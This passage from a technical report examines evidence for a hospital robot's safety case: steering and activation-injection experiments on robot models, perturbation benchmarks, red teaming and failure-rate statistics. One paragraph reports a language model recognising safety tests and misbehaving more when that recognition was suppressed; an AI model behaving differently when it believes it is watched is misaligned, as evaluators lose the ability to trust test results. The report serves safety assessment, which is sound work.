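For a model called X-VLA, the order was reversed, with a success rate of 80% with averaging and 51% without. The best method can therefore differ between models, and a safety case that relies on an autoencoder should report how well the robot works with the reconstruction in place.

### Steering

To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, engineers can steer it. They add its direction $v$ to the activations while the robot is working,

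$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and see whether the movement changes in the way the feature's name predicts. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, were among the first to steer large robot models. They used single neurons because training a sparse autoencoder takes more data than robot researchers usually have. In the layers they studied, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the layer's output, and they identified the words that the model associates with that list. They put neurons with words related to "fast" in one group and neurons with words related to "slow" in another, then held one group at a time at a chosen activation level.

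In ten simulated tasks with OpenVLA, the arm moved about 28% further on average when researchers changed the "fast" neurons than when they changed the "slow" ones. They also report steering a real arm. The model's robot training taught it only to produce movements, but meanings it had learned from text still affected how the arm moved. The size of the effect varied a lot with how many neurons they changed and how strongly, so the hospital could not use such neurons as a speed limiter.

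Swann and colleagues steered features from their autoencoder. One was normally active when the gripper was above an object, just before gripping it. When they kept this feature active, the robot hovered over the object and did not pick it up. Another was active while the robot carried something to its destination. When they switched that feature on, the robot went straight to the destination without gripping the object, and in one task it pushed the basket out of the way. However, many other features with clear meanings had little effect or unpredictable effects.

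Forcing a feature on can even have the opposite effect to the one its name suggests. Ahmed and colleagues could make the arm move in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement features in OpenVLA. But when they forced on a feature in $\pi_{0.5}$ that normally accompanied movement in one direction, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%. They attribute this to the way $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes its decisions and still consider the name correct. An engineer who used a "move away from the patient" feature without testing it could push the arm towards the patient.

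### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy goes to an object or to the place where the object stood during training. They couldn't find out by steering single features, because if a tin of soup always stood in the same spot, every feature that represents the tin also represents the spot. They therefore replaced whole sets of activations.

First they let the robot complete task A and recorded its activations. Then they gave it a different scene and instruction, task B. At each time step, they overwrote the activations in certain layers with those from the same step of task A:

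$$H^{B}_{t,k} \leftarrow H^{A}_{t,k}, \qquad k \in K$$

Here $H_{t,k}$ stands for the activations of layer $k$ at time $t$, A and B mark the task they come from, and $K$ is the set of layers to overwrite. The cameras still show scene B. Grant and colleagues reasoned that a policy with a real concept of its task would use scene B to find the right object, while a policy that had stored a path would repeat the path from task A.

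An early version of the study by Grant and colleagues covered three models and about 25,000 rollouts. The current version covers five vision-language-action models (VLAs) and a small model that takes no instructions, with more than 420,000 rollouts across all experiments. To measure the effect of injection, they checked whether the robot's movements were more like those of task A or task B.

| Model | Episodes | Followed task A, leaving out near-ties | Followed task A, counting everything |
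|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% (by gripper velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (by gripper velocity) |

The result for $\pi_{0.5}$ is the same either way, but the result for GR00T almost disappears. GR00T's lower figure comes from a different measure and only 180 episodes, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines 78.6% for injections into the layers that produce movements and 25.6% for injections into the vision and language layers.

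As a control, Grant and colleagues injected random numbers of the same overall size as the recorded activations into $\pi_{0.5}$. The movements then resembled task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would produce. So making the network repeat task A depends on the content of the activations, not just on disturbing the network.

Much of the $\pi_{0.5}$ result has a simpler explanation, though. Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that produce its movements, at every position in the chunk, which left almost no computation that the picture of scene B could affect. In simulation, when the network also started from the same random numbers as before, it produced exactly the movement from task A. The robot would therefore repeat the old path whether the earlier layers had found an object or recalled a place. In SmolVLA, they could overwrite only part of each layer's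 output, which may explain some of the difference between the two models.

They repeated the experiment on a real arm. They trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on seven tabletop tasks, which it completed in 76.2% of trials, and swapped activations between two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The arm did the task the injected activations came from in all 26 rollouts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and never did so without injection. In another test, they moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had been during the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 rollouts and closed on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there.

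Without injection, the same policy reached the moved object, so this result does not refute the claim that the policy locates the object named in the instruction. The 50 rollouts show that the injected activations specify a movement to a fixed place, but not how the policy chooses that place in normal operation.

A simpler experiment by Grant and colleagues is better evidence against the claim. In simulation, they changed the name of the object in the instruction, left the scene as it was, and compared where $\pi_{0.5}$'s gripper ended up. They found no significant difference in any of three groups of tasks (220, 180 and 60 rollouts), although the last group was too small to show much. The policy did need an instruction, since its success rate in one group of tasks fell from 91.0% to 31.6% when the instruction was empty. But the object's name did not seem to determine where the arm went.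 For this version of $\pi_{0.5}$ and these tasks, a safety case could not claim that the robot goes to whatever object a person names.

### How the instruction affects the movement

An instruction can still affect movement in other ways. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler in scenes where several tasks were possible, and $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes. They then added a single direction, calculated from runs with the real instruction, to the activations at the positions of the missing words. The robot succeeded in 113 of 150 episodes with this direction, compared with 6 with a random one. One explanation that fits both this result and the renaming experiment is that the instruction as a whole selects a task the robot has learned, and a new noun in a familiar sentence is not enough to change the selection.

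Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked more closely at which words matter. They took 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO and altered the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("left" to "right"), naming objects that were not in the scene, or deleting the instruction.

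To find out where the words affect the movement, they used activation patching. They ran the model on the altered instruction but restored the original activations in one layer $k$, then calculated

$$\text{effect}_k = E(\text{layer } k \text{ restored}) - E(\text{nothing restored})$$

$E$ is the error in the model's predicted movement, measured against the recorded movement. A large effect means that the layer carries information from the instruction that influences the movement.

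In tests, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 both reacted strongly to an empty instruction and even more to reversed directions, but relatively little to general words or absent objects. The weak reaction to absent objects fits the renaming experiment. $\pi_{0.5}$ reacted more to changes in verbs, and GR00T more to changes in nouns. The instruction had its main effect in GR00T's early layers, but in $\pi_{0.5}$ it acted in the earliest layers and some later ones.

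None of this shows that either model understands directions. Wulff and Cangelosi always compared the prediction with the original recording. If the robot went left in the recording and the altered instruction said "right", a model that correctly turned right would have a large error, and so would a confused one. The researchers ran no rollouts that could distinguish the two.

Their results also show that attribution patching can be unreliable. Researchers often use this faster calculation to estimate the effects of activation patching, which is slow because the model has to run again for every layer. For GR00T, the estimates agreed closely with the real effects, with a correlation of 0.946, but for $\pi_{0.5}$ the correlation was 0.089, which is practically none. The hospital robot's maker would therefore have to compare attribution patching with full patching on its own model before using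 it.

### Models that recognise a test

Another reason to look inside a model is that it might behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the activations linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

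The robot studies described above did not look for this behaviour. Many VLAs have a language backbone, but that alone doesn't show that they recognise tests or behave differently when they do. A robot could also behave differently in a test for a much simpler reason. The maker's trial room may have bare walls, bright lights and the same five volunteers, and the policy may have learned to move more slowly in rooms like that.

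A probe could probably distinguish the activations in the trial room from those on the ward, since the two places look different. The maker would then have to test whether this difference affects the robot's behaviour. To do so, the maker could suppress the direction the probe found, repeat some of the trials and count the spills. If the robot spilled more often than it did after an equally large random change to the activations, the earlier trials might have made it look safer than it is.

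### What this evidence can support in a safety case

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a template for using such evidence, written in Goal Structuring Notation. The template's top claim is that people can understand the model well enough for a stated purpose. To support this claim, engineers must show that they use the right method in the right context and present the results in the right format. The method must explain what people need to know and be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model really works. The context covers who needs the explanation, when and where.

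Ward and Habli describe a system that diagnoses eye disease with two networks. The first turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and the second makes a diagnosis from the map. Neither network is understandable on its own, but doctors can inspect the map, which is how they normally work.

The subtasks that $\pi_{0.5}$ writes, such as "pick up the cup", look like a similar intermediate step, and a nurse could read one to know what the robot is about to do. The doctors' map is useful because the diagnosis depends on it, so the maker would have to test whether the robot's movement depends on the subtask before showing subtasks to nurses on a screen. If the arm goes to the same place whichever object the text names, the subtask does not faithfully explain the movement.

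Ward and Habli warn that an explanation that looks accurate can still mislead people, for instance because it misses what causes the behaviour. They also say that methods that explain a whole model let engineers reason about all its possible future outcomes. The methods described here can't do that for a VLA, because they explain only parts of the model on recorded tasks.

Examining a model's internal workings can help engineers diagnose failures. If a robot moves confidently to the wrong place, Grant and colleagues suggest looking first at the layers that produce movements. If it barely moves, the vision and language layers are more likely to be at fault. These rules apply only to models in which the two sets of layers are separate. Engineers can also use the model's internal features to watch for failures while the robot works.

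Inspection can refute a claim about how the model works. In $\pi_{0.5}$, for example, steering some features had the opposite effect to the one their names suggested, which refuted the assumption that steering always follows the name. Inspection can also help engineers choose tests. If they suspect that a policy has learned fixed positions, they can move objects slightly, which sharply lowers many models' benchmark scores.

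Inspection can't provide a failure rate. An injection's success in 26 of 26 rollouts measures how reliably engineers can redirect the arm. It doesn't measure how often the robot fails in ordinary use on a ward, where no activations are injected.

Inspection cannot prove that a model contains no harmful mechanism. Engineers examine only the features their autoencoder found, in the situations they recorded. Switching a feature off may also fail to reveal what it does. Depending on the model, Grant and colleagues saw no change in 28% to 92% of such tests, probably because several features carried the same information. A feature may therefore be part of a harmful mechanism even if switching it off changes nothing.

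The hospital could use Ward and Habli's pattern to argue that the robot holds the cup still because it detects a hand near the cup.

| Part of the pattern | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|
| Right method | The maker used probes, features and steering on the exact model the hospital will use, and compared the results with random changes |
| Right context | The maker did this before approval and will repeat it for every new version, and the results reach both its engineers and the outside assessor |
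| Right format | Engineers get the recordings and measurements; the ward manager gets pairs of videos and a plain description of which patients the robot may not react to |

Suppose the maker records 600 handovers with volunteers and lukewarm water. A probe detects early reaches with 97% accuracy. One of the autoencoder's features is active during nearly all of these reaches, and switching it on makes the arm pause. These results seem to support the claim.

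The assessor then asks for recordings that separate reaching from leaning. When volunteers lean forward with their hands under the blanket, the feature is active in 35 of 40 recordings. When they lie flat and reach sideways for the cup, it is active in only 9 of 40. This feature evidently responds to leaning much more than to hands, so the maker can no longer use it to support the claim. Another feature may still detect hands, so the result doesn't prove that the robot will spill tea on someone lying flat.

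The assessor records the finding as an undercutting defeater against the report on the handover trials, in which every volunteer was sitting up. The maker can answer it by repeating the trials with people lying flat and counting the spills.

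## Testing behaviour under hard conditions, and how much a test can show

Repeating the handover trials with people lying flat is a perturbation test, in which the maker changes one aspect of a familiar task and measures how often the robot still succeeds. Researchers run most such tests in simulation, where a robot can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. Many of these tests use LIBERO, the benchmark used in several of the experiments on model internals, or one of its harder versions.

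### The standard LIBERO tasks

In LIBERO, a simulated arm moves household objects. A typical instruction is to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. The usual test has 40 tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The policy attempts each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 rollouts, and the simulator checks whether the objects ended up where they should.

Scores on this test are close to the maximum. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds in 96.9% of rollouts, and *HABILIS Brain 0* (Pahk, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.55% for its own policy.

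These scores say little about how a policy copes with change, because the test tasks are also the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe a task as an instruction $l$, a check for success $G$, and a setting made up of the visual surroundings $\mathcal{W}$, the objects $\mathcal{O}$ and their starting arrangement $R_0$. If a prime marks the test version of each, standard LIBERO has

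$$l' = l, \quad \mathcal{W}' = \mathcal{W}, \quad \mathcal{O}' = \mathcal{O}, \quad G' = G, \quad R_0' \approx R_0$$

Only the starting positions differ from training, and a person can hardly see the difference. A policy that had memorised 40 arm movements could therefore do very well.

Zhou and colleagues give examples of policies that seem to rely on memory. When they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm reached for the place where it usually stood. The arm also made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. One policy could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in a single instruction. A follow-up from the same university, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), describes similar behaviour but warns that such examples don't prove reliance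 on memory. Measuring how often a policy fails under each kind of change is more informative.

### LIBERO-PRO: moved objects and new tasks

The LIBERO-PRO benchmark changes its tasks in five ways, one at a time. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports its own results alongside those of earlier policies. The table gives success rates averaged over the four groups of tasks.

| What changes | OpenVLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ | RageVLA |
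|---|---|---|---|
| The look of the objects | 93% | 96% | 72% |
| The wording of the instruction | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| The surroundings | 68% | 53% | 86% |
| The positions of the objects, which swap places | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| The task itself | 0% | 1% | 52% |

The first two changes leave the original movement correct, so a policy that repeats it still succeeds. LIBERO-PRO's overall score averages these easy results with the hard ones. OpenVLA scored 52% overall, although it scored zero whenever objects swapped places or the task changed. Pahk and colleagues' policy scored 99.55% on the standard tasks and 51.09% on LIBERO-PRO.

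Newer policies do better on the two hard changes. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average of 45.0% on them, compared with 11.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$. RageVLA averages 55%. Singh and Kanjilal, who work at a start-up, trained it on LIBERO demonstrations they had altered by computer, moving and rotating every object. They also gave it a separate list of the objects and their positions.

To find out whether RageVLA uses that list, the researchers shuffled the positions in it and left the camera images unchanged. Success on the Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though every object was in its usual place. A policy that was only repeating a stored movement would have been unaffected. However, RageVLA recognises only LIBERO's own objects, and the researchers have tested it only in simulation.

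Another test moves the target object a measured distance along one axis of the table. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in all 200 rollouts with the target in its usual place. Its success rate fell to 91% when the target was 7 cm away, 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm, 11% at 28 cm and zero at 35 cm. The object was out of reach in half of the attempts at 35 cm, but $\pi_{0.5}$ also failed the other half.

A curve like this is more useful to the hospital than a single score. If patients push their cups up to 20 cm across the bedside table, the maker has to test the robot over at least that range. The maker can measure the curve without knowing whether the arm goes to a remembered place or misjudges the new one. Finding that out would mean inspecting the model's internal workings.

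Some of the scores may reflect a fault in the test. For tasks that change the goal, LIBERO-PRO puts the new instruction in the task file, but many test programs take the instruction from the file's name, which still describes the old task. The policy is then given the old instruction and marked as failing because it did not carry out the new one. Singh and Kanjilal could not find out which published scores have this fault. They cite a re-evaluation, posted in an online discussion, in which $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction. That is still a poor result, but much higher than the 1% in the table.

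LIBERO-Plus, another version of the benchmark, has a similar problem. According to *ELMO* (2026), its instructions can contain leftover text from file names, such as a camera-position label, which testers have to remove. The hospital's assessor should therefore ask for a log of the exact words and images the policy received in each trial.

### LIBERO-Plus: changes in what the robot sees

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, created 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, in seven categories. They tested policies available in 2025, including OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same variants. The last column comes from pooling their counts over the four groups of tasks.

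| Category | What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The outside camera's distance, position or angle | 56% | 69% |
| Robot | The arm's starting pose | 32% | 80% |
| Language | The instruction is longer, more indirect or needs more reasoning | 80% | 86% |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 89% | 96% |
| Background | The texture of the room or the table | 93% | 96% |
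| Noise | Blur and other faults in the image | 76% | 88% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a shifted target object | 74% | 87% |
| All variants | | 70% | 85% |

Policies have improved. The original OpenVLA scored 16% across all variants. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy that scores 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. The camera remains a weak point for $\pi_{0.5}$, which matters on a ward, where a nurse could bump into the robot and knock its camera out of line.

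A policy can do well in the language category without following instructions. OpenVLA-OFT tolerated rewording because the words had little effect on its actions. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, its success on the Object tasks hardly changed. When they named a different object in the same scene and changed the goal to match, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often still went for the original object.

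The policies tolerated poor light because a camera on the wrist showed them the object up close. Three of them still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts with only the outside camera blacked out, but policies failed almost completely with all cameras blacked out. The hospital's robot might therefore work well in a dim room but fail if tea splashes on the wrist camera, so the maker should test each camera separately.

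### Why the same policy scores 85% on one test and 53% on another

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that $\pi_{0.5}$ scores 96.9% on standard LIBERO, 11.2 points lower on LIBERO-Plus, and 43.6 points lower on LIBERO-PRO, at 53.3%. Their comparison leaves out changes to the surroundings. They attribute the difference to LIBERO-Plus mostly changing what the robot sees, while LIBERO-PRO also changes what it has to do. $\pi_{0.5}$ copes well as long as the movement it learned is still the right one. The division isn't perfect, since LIBERO-Plus also shifts some objects and changes the arm's starting pose, but it fits most of the results.

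Tang and colleagues trained their model differently. They started with a general reasoning model that accepts text and images, and let it practise in simulation by trial and error, without demonstrations. Before each movement, the model writes out its reasoning and then specifies where the gripper should go next. Its success rate on the standard tasks is 74.4%, lower than that of $\pi_{0.5}$, but it falls by only about 12 points on each of the harder benchmarks. The model succeeds in 57.5% of rollouts with objects swapped and 57.4% with a new task in a familiar scene.

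Tang and colleagues give $\pi_{0.5}$ a score of 0.75% on the new tasks. That is the average of the same published scores that may be affected by the instruction fault, so the 26% from the re-evaluation is probably a fairer comparison, though the reasoning model would still be well ahead.

For the hospital, though, this model's slowness is a serious drawback. Even on a very fast computer, it reasons for about 4.3 seconds before each move, and in rare cases for more than half a minute. A patient can reach for a cup and tip it over in less time. The standard benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem, because nothing in the scene moves while the model computes its next move.

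### Changes while the robot is working

LIBERO-Pro2.0 adds changes of this kind, with 22 in place before the robot starts and 20 that happen during the task: an object moves, something blocks the arm's path, or the camera feed fails. People checked every altered task over six rounds to make sure it was still possible. The researchers then tested 17 policies on eight tasks held back for evaluation.

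Every policy succeeded less often when conditions changed. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 93.3% to 66.7% with changes made before the task and to 73.8% with changes made during it. The best average with changes beforehand was 71.2%. A different policy, LingBot-VA, had the best average with changes during the task, at 81.8%. A policy that does well with one kind of change may do badly with the other. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the container it had to fill started in a new place, but in only 29.2% when someone moved the container partway through. With changes to the camera, it succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the change came beforehand and 60.8% when it came during the task.

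On a ward, patients will move their tables while the robot is approaching. A maker who rearranges the tables only before each test starts could easily miss the failures that occur when a table moves during the approach.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also compares ways a robot can respond after a disturbance. Pausing raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of five policies, including $\pi_{0.5}$, but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Replaying the movement from an undisturbed run made every policy worse on average. A hospital therefore can't assume that a pause will help, and the maker has to test it with the policy the robot uses.

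Extra training on particular kinds of change helps much more with some kinds than with others. The researchers trained $\pi_{0.5}$ further on five kinds, using eight tasks with ten demonstrations for each, and tested it on other tasks. Its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the way, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with the cameras out of alignment. Fei and colleagues also found uneven gains in 2025. Extra training raised one policy's camera score from 56% to 93%, but its score for new starting poses only from 22% to 30%.

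A maker can raise a robot's perturbation score by training it on the kinds of change used in the test, but the score is then weaker evidence about how the robot will handle changes it has never encountered. An independent assessor could keep a few kinds of change secret until the final test.

### Successful runs with worse movement

All the scores so far count a run as a success if the objects end up in the right place. In one of Higham and colleagues' examples, $\pi_{0.5}$ drops a bowl, picks it up again and puts it on the plate. This counts as a success, although the same drop would have spilled a cup of tea.

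Higham and colleagues looked only at successful runs and measured how the arm moved. Their measures include the duration, the total opening and closing of the gripper, and the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. If $x_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, the jerk at that step is approximately

$$\left\| \frac{x_{t+3} - 3x_{t+2} + 3x_{t+1} - x_t}{(\Delta t)^3} \right\|$$

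A high value means abrupt movement, the kind that makes a full cup slop over.

With the camera moved, $\pi_{0.5}$ and VLANeXt, another recent policy, succeeded about equally often on the Spatial tasks, in 69.7% and 68.0% of runs. But compared with undisturbed runs, $\pi_{0.5}$'s successful runs took 22.5% longer, had 24.1% more jerk and used 37.8% more gripper movement. For VLANeXt, the increases were 4.2%, 3.2% and 2.5%. These figures are medians over ten tasks.

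Across 63 combinations of policy, task group and change, larger drops in success tended to go with rougher movement, but the correlations were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.56. A drop in success is therefore some evidence of rougher movement, but it cannot replace measuring the movement itself.

The study probably misses the roughest movement because it leaves out failed runs. This might also explain the odd result that successful runs became more alike under some changes. The robot may have lost its ability to recover from a bad grip, so that only runs without one succeeded and were counted. The measures are also very general, so extra gripper movement may mean a dropped object or only a second attempt to grasp it. Since all the runs took place in simulation, nobody knows whether $\pi_{0.5}$ would show the same difference on a real arm.

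The hospital robot's maker can avoid some of these problems by measuring what matters on the ward. For every trial, including the failures, it could record the cup's largest tilt, the gripper's speed near the person, and any liquid spilled.

### Answering a safety question and acting safely

The tests above show whether a robot can do what it is told. The hospital also has to know whether the robot will refuse to bring breakfast to a patient who is about to have surgery. This is a question of semantic safety, and the easiest way to test it is to ask the model questions. Sinha and colleagues cite one such benchmark, ASIMOV, which Pierre Sermanet and colleagues published in 2025. In a test of this kind, the model receives a description of a situation and a question about what a robot should do, and a program marks the answer. Developers can cover thousands of situations that nobody would want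 to stage.

If a model answers that it is fine to serve peanuts to a patient with a peanut allergy, that is a clear warning, and nobody should let it choose trays. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because any harm would come from the robot arm's actions, which may not match the answer. Sinha and colleagues describe robots whose stated plan shows an understanding of the task but whose actions contradict it. Similarly, when Grant and colleagues told $\pi_{0.5}$ not to do a task, it nearly always did it anyway.

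The gap may be smaller for general reasoning models that control a robot directly, since the same model reasons about the request and chooses the movement. In a demonstration by Tang and colleagues, such a model had to test whether a liquid was alkaline. It chose the right one of three chemicals and used the robot's arm to add it. This is a single example of knowledge guiding an action, and it does not measure how often the model would refuse a dangerous action.

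The hospital therefore needs trials in which the robot has to act. In a mock ward, the maker could tell the robot "Give him his tea" twice, with the same volunteer in the same bed, but change the volunteer's record so that it allows drinks in one trial and forbids them before surgery in the other. The robot passes only if it delivers the tea when drinks are allowed and refuses when they are forbidden. Because the two scenes look identical, it can't pass by reacting to the volunteer's appearance, and a robot that refuses everything fails half the trials.

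Reworded requests can defeat a model's refusals, so the trials should not depend on a single phrasing.

Errors in these trials differ in severity, and Sinha and colleagues recommend that safety scores take this into account. A simple error count would treat a robot that wrongly withholds a biscuit the same as one that serves peanuts to the wrong patient.

### Searching for failures

Testers can't try every combination of patient, table, cup and light, so they need a way to choose which to test. One option is automated red teaming, in which a program searches for conditions that make the policy fail. Sinha and colleagues describe it as standard practice for AI systems but still new in robotics. One of their examples is *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), in which Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues alter the look of a scene to make a policy fail without damaging a robot.

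For the hospital's ward, such a search might start from ordinary camera images of a handover. A program would edit them to add low sun through the window, a patterned blanket or a metal bed rail, then look for edits that change the robot's planned movement. If the patterned blanket made the arm aim 10 cm too far left, the maker would buy such a blanket and repeat the handover with a real robot and lukewarm water to check whether the predicted failure happens.

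A search like this cannot provide a failure rate, because it is designed to find bad cases. If it finds 40 failures in 1,000 edited scenes, the robot won't necessarily fail in 4% of deliveries. To estimate that rate, the maker would also need to know how common those scenes are on the ward. If the search finds no failures, the robot may still fail in scenes that the program didn't try or couldn't create with the edits available to it.

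Edited pictures also don't react to the robot, so testers need a simulator to follow a whole handover. In an ordinary simulator, programmers specify the shapes of objects and the laws of motion. In a learned simulator, also called a world model, a neural network predicts what the cameras will show after each movement. The policy uses the predicted images to choose its next movement, and the cycle repeats. Google's Gemini Robotics team evaluated its own policies this way in 2025, using the video-generating model Veo.

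Learned simulators are attractive for testing hazards that are too dangerous to stage, but Sinha and colleagues point out that these simulators struggle to predict events that are not in their training data. They also note that most robot data show experts succeeding. A simulator trained on thousands of smooth handovers and hardly any spills may therefore show a cup staying upright when a real one would tip over.

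The maker has to compare any simulator's predictions with real trials. Results from Tang and colleagues show how difficult this is with few trials. They tested three versions of their model on picking up objects and lining up blocks, first in an ordinary simulator and then on a real two-armed robot. The simulated figures below are weighted to match the real trials, two thirds of which involved picking up objects.

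| Version of the model | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Before robot training | 11% | 0 of 30 |
| Trained on LIBERO | 32% | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Also trained on these two tasks in simulation | 74% | 18 of 30 (60%) |

The simulator ranked the versions correctly but overestimated the success rate each time. However, the real robot was a different model from the simulated one, and 30 trials give only a rough estimate. With 18 successes in 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the real success rate runs from about 41% to 77%, which includes the simulated result. The comparison supports using the simulator to choose between versions, but doesn't show how far to trust its percentages. The uncertainty would be far too large for the hospital's spill target.

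### What trials without a failure show

Suppose the hospital robot completes $n$ trials without a spill. If the true probability of a spill in each trial is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ makes a long clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of $p$ for which the probability of the clean run would be below 5%. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

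$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. The hospital accepts at most one spill in 100,000 deliveries, so the bound is 100 times too high. To meet that target, the maker would need about 300,000 deliveries without a spill, which would take just over two years at 400 deliveries a day.

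The clean run of 3,000 is also weak evidence because a robot that spilled once in 10,000 deliveries, ten times the accepted rate, would still have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a spill.

Splitting the claim, as the hospital did earlier, reduces the amount of testing needed. Testing the handover target of one spill in 200,000 directly would take about 600,000 ordinary deliveries. To test the limit of one spill in 4,000 early reaches, the maker needs only about 12,000 staged reaches with no spills. A team staging one a minute for eight hours a day would finish in 25 days.

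The robot must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A robot that spilled on average once in 4,000 early reaches would have only a 5% chance of completing all 12,000 without a spill. If it spilled once in 40,000, the chance would be 74%.

If the robot spills once, the safety case can still succeed. With one failure the bound is about $4.7/n$, so the maker would need roughly 19,000 trials in total. But it can't keep testing until the results look good, because with enough attempts a robot that spills too often will eventually have a lucky stretch. The maker should decide in advance how many trials to run and what to do after a failure, or use a statistical method that allows for repeated checks. It must also report every spill, and if it changes the model after one, it must restart the count from zero.

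The assumption that patients reach early in one delivery out of 50 needs a margin of its own. Suppose nurses watch 1,000 deliveries and see 20 early reaches. The observed rate is exactly one in 50, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.9%. Multiplying that by one in 4,000 gives

$$0.029 \times \frac{1}{4{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{138{,}000}$$

which misses the handover target of one in 200,000. Each of the two bounds also has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined result has a confidence of only about 90%. The hospital can have the nurses watch more deliveries, which is cheap, or require more staged reaches.

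The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 volunteers each take part in 100 handovers, the maker has 3,000 trials but only 30 people. Suppose the robot spills only on people with a certain kind of tremor, and none of the 30 has it. For estimating the share of people the robot can't serve safely, the sample size is 30, so the upper bound is about 10%. More trials with the same volunteers won't lower it.

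### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulated trials cost little to run, so makers would like to count them as evidence of safety. Sinha and colleagues call for statistically rigorous ways to combine many imperfect tests with a few real-world ones, and cite 2026 work on this by Apurva Badithela and colleagues. A common statistical approach is to run some trials in pairs, one in simulation and one on the real robot with the same starting conditions, and use the pairs to correct the simulator.

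Let $s$ be 1 if a simulated trial succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $r$ be the same for a real trial. With $N$ simulated trials and $n$ pairs, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(r_j - s_j\right)$$

The first part is the simulator's result, and the second is its average error. Suppose 10,000 simulated handovers have a success rate of 88%. In 100 separate pairs of simulated and real handovers, the simulated robot succeeds 88 times and the real one 80 times, so the correction is −8 points and the estimate is 80%.

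If the simulator is good, this estimate is more precise than one from real trials alone. When $N$ is very large, its variance is close to the variance of $r - s$ divided by $n$. Suppose the real success rate is 80% and the simulator agrees with the real robot in 90% of pairs, with errors equally common in both directions. The variance of $r - s$ is then 0.10, while the variance of $r$ alone is 0.16, so 100 pairs provide as much information as 160 real trials. If the simulator agrees in only 80% of pairs, the variance of $r - s$ rises to 0.20, and the maker would do better to ignore the simulator. More refined methods give a poor simulator less weight.

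Most of this benefit disappears for rare failures. The real robot can spill either when the simulated one spills or when it doesn't, so

$$P(\text{real spill}) \le P(\text{simulated spill}) + P(\text{real spill, no simulated spill})$$

A million simulated handovers can make the first term on the right very small, but only paired real trials can limit the second term. If none of $n$ pairs shows such a disagreement, the bound on the second term is again about $3/n$. To support a claimed rate of one spill in 4,000, the maker still needs about 12,000 real reaches. With 200 pairs, it can only claim a rate below 1.5%, however many simulated trials it runs.

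Developers could run fewer real trials if they assumed, for instance, that the simulator's errors are similar in ordinary and difficult handovers, but they would have to state and defend that assumption in the safety case. Simulation is still valuable for finding the difficult handovers, comparing versions of the model and deciding which real trials to run.

### Conditions outside the test

Every bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the maker completes 300,000 deliveries without a spill, all to people sitting up. The bound calculated from these trials is correct for people sitting up, but on the ward one delivery in 100 goes to a patient lying flat, and the robot spills on these patients one time in ten. The overall rate is then one spill in 1,000 deliveries, a hundred times the hospital's limit.

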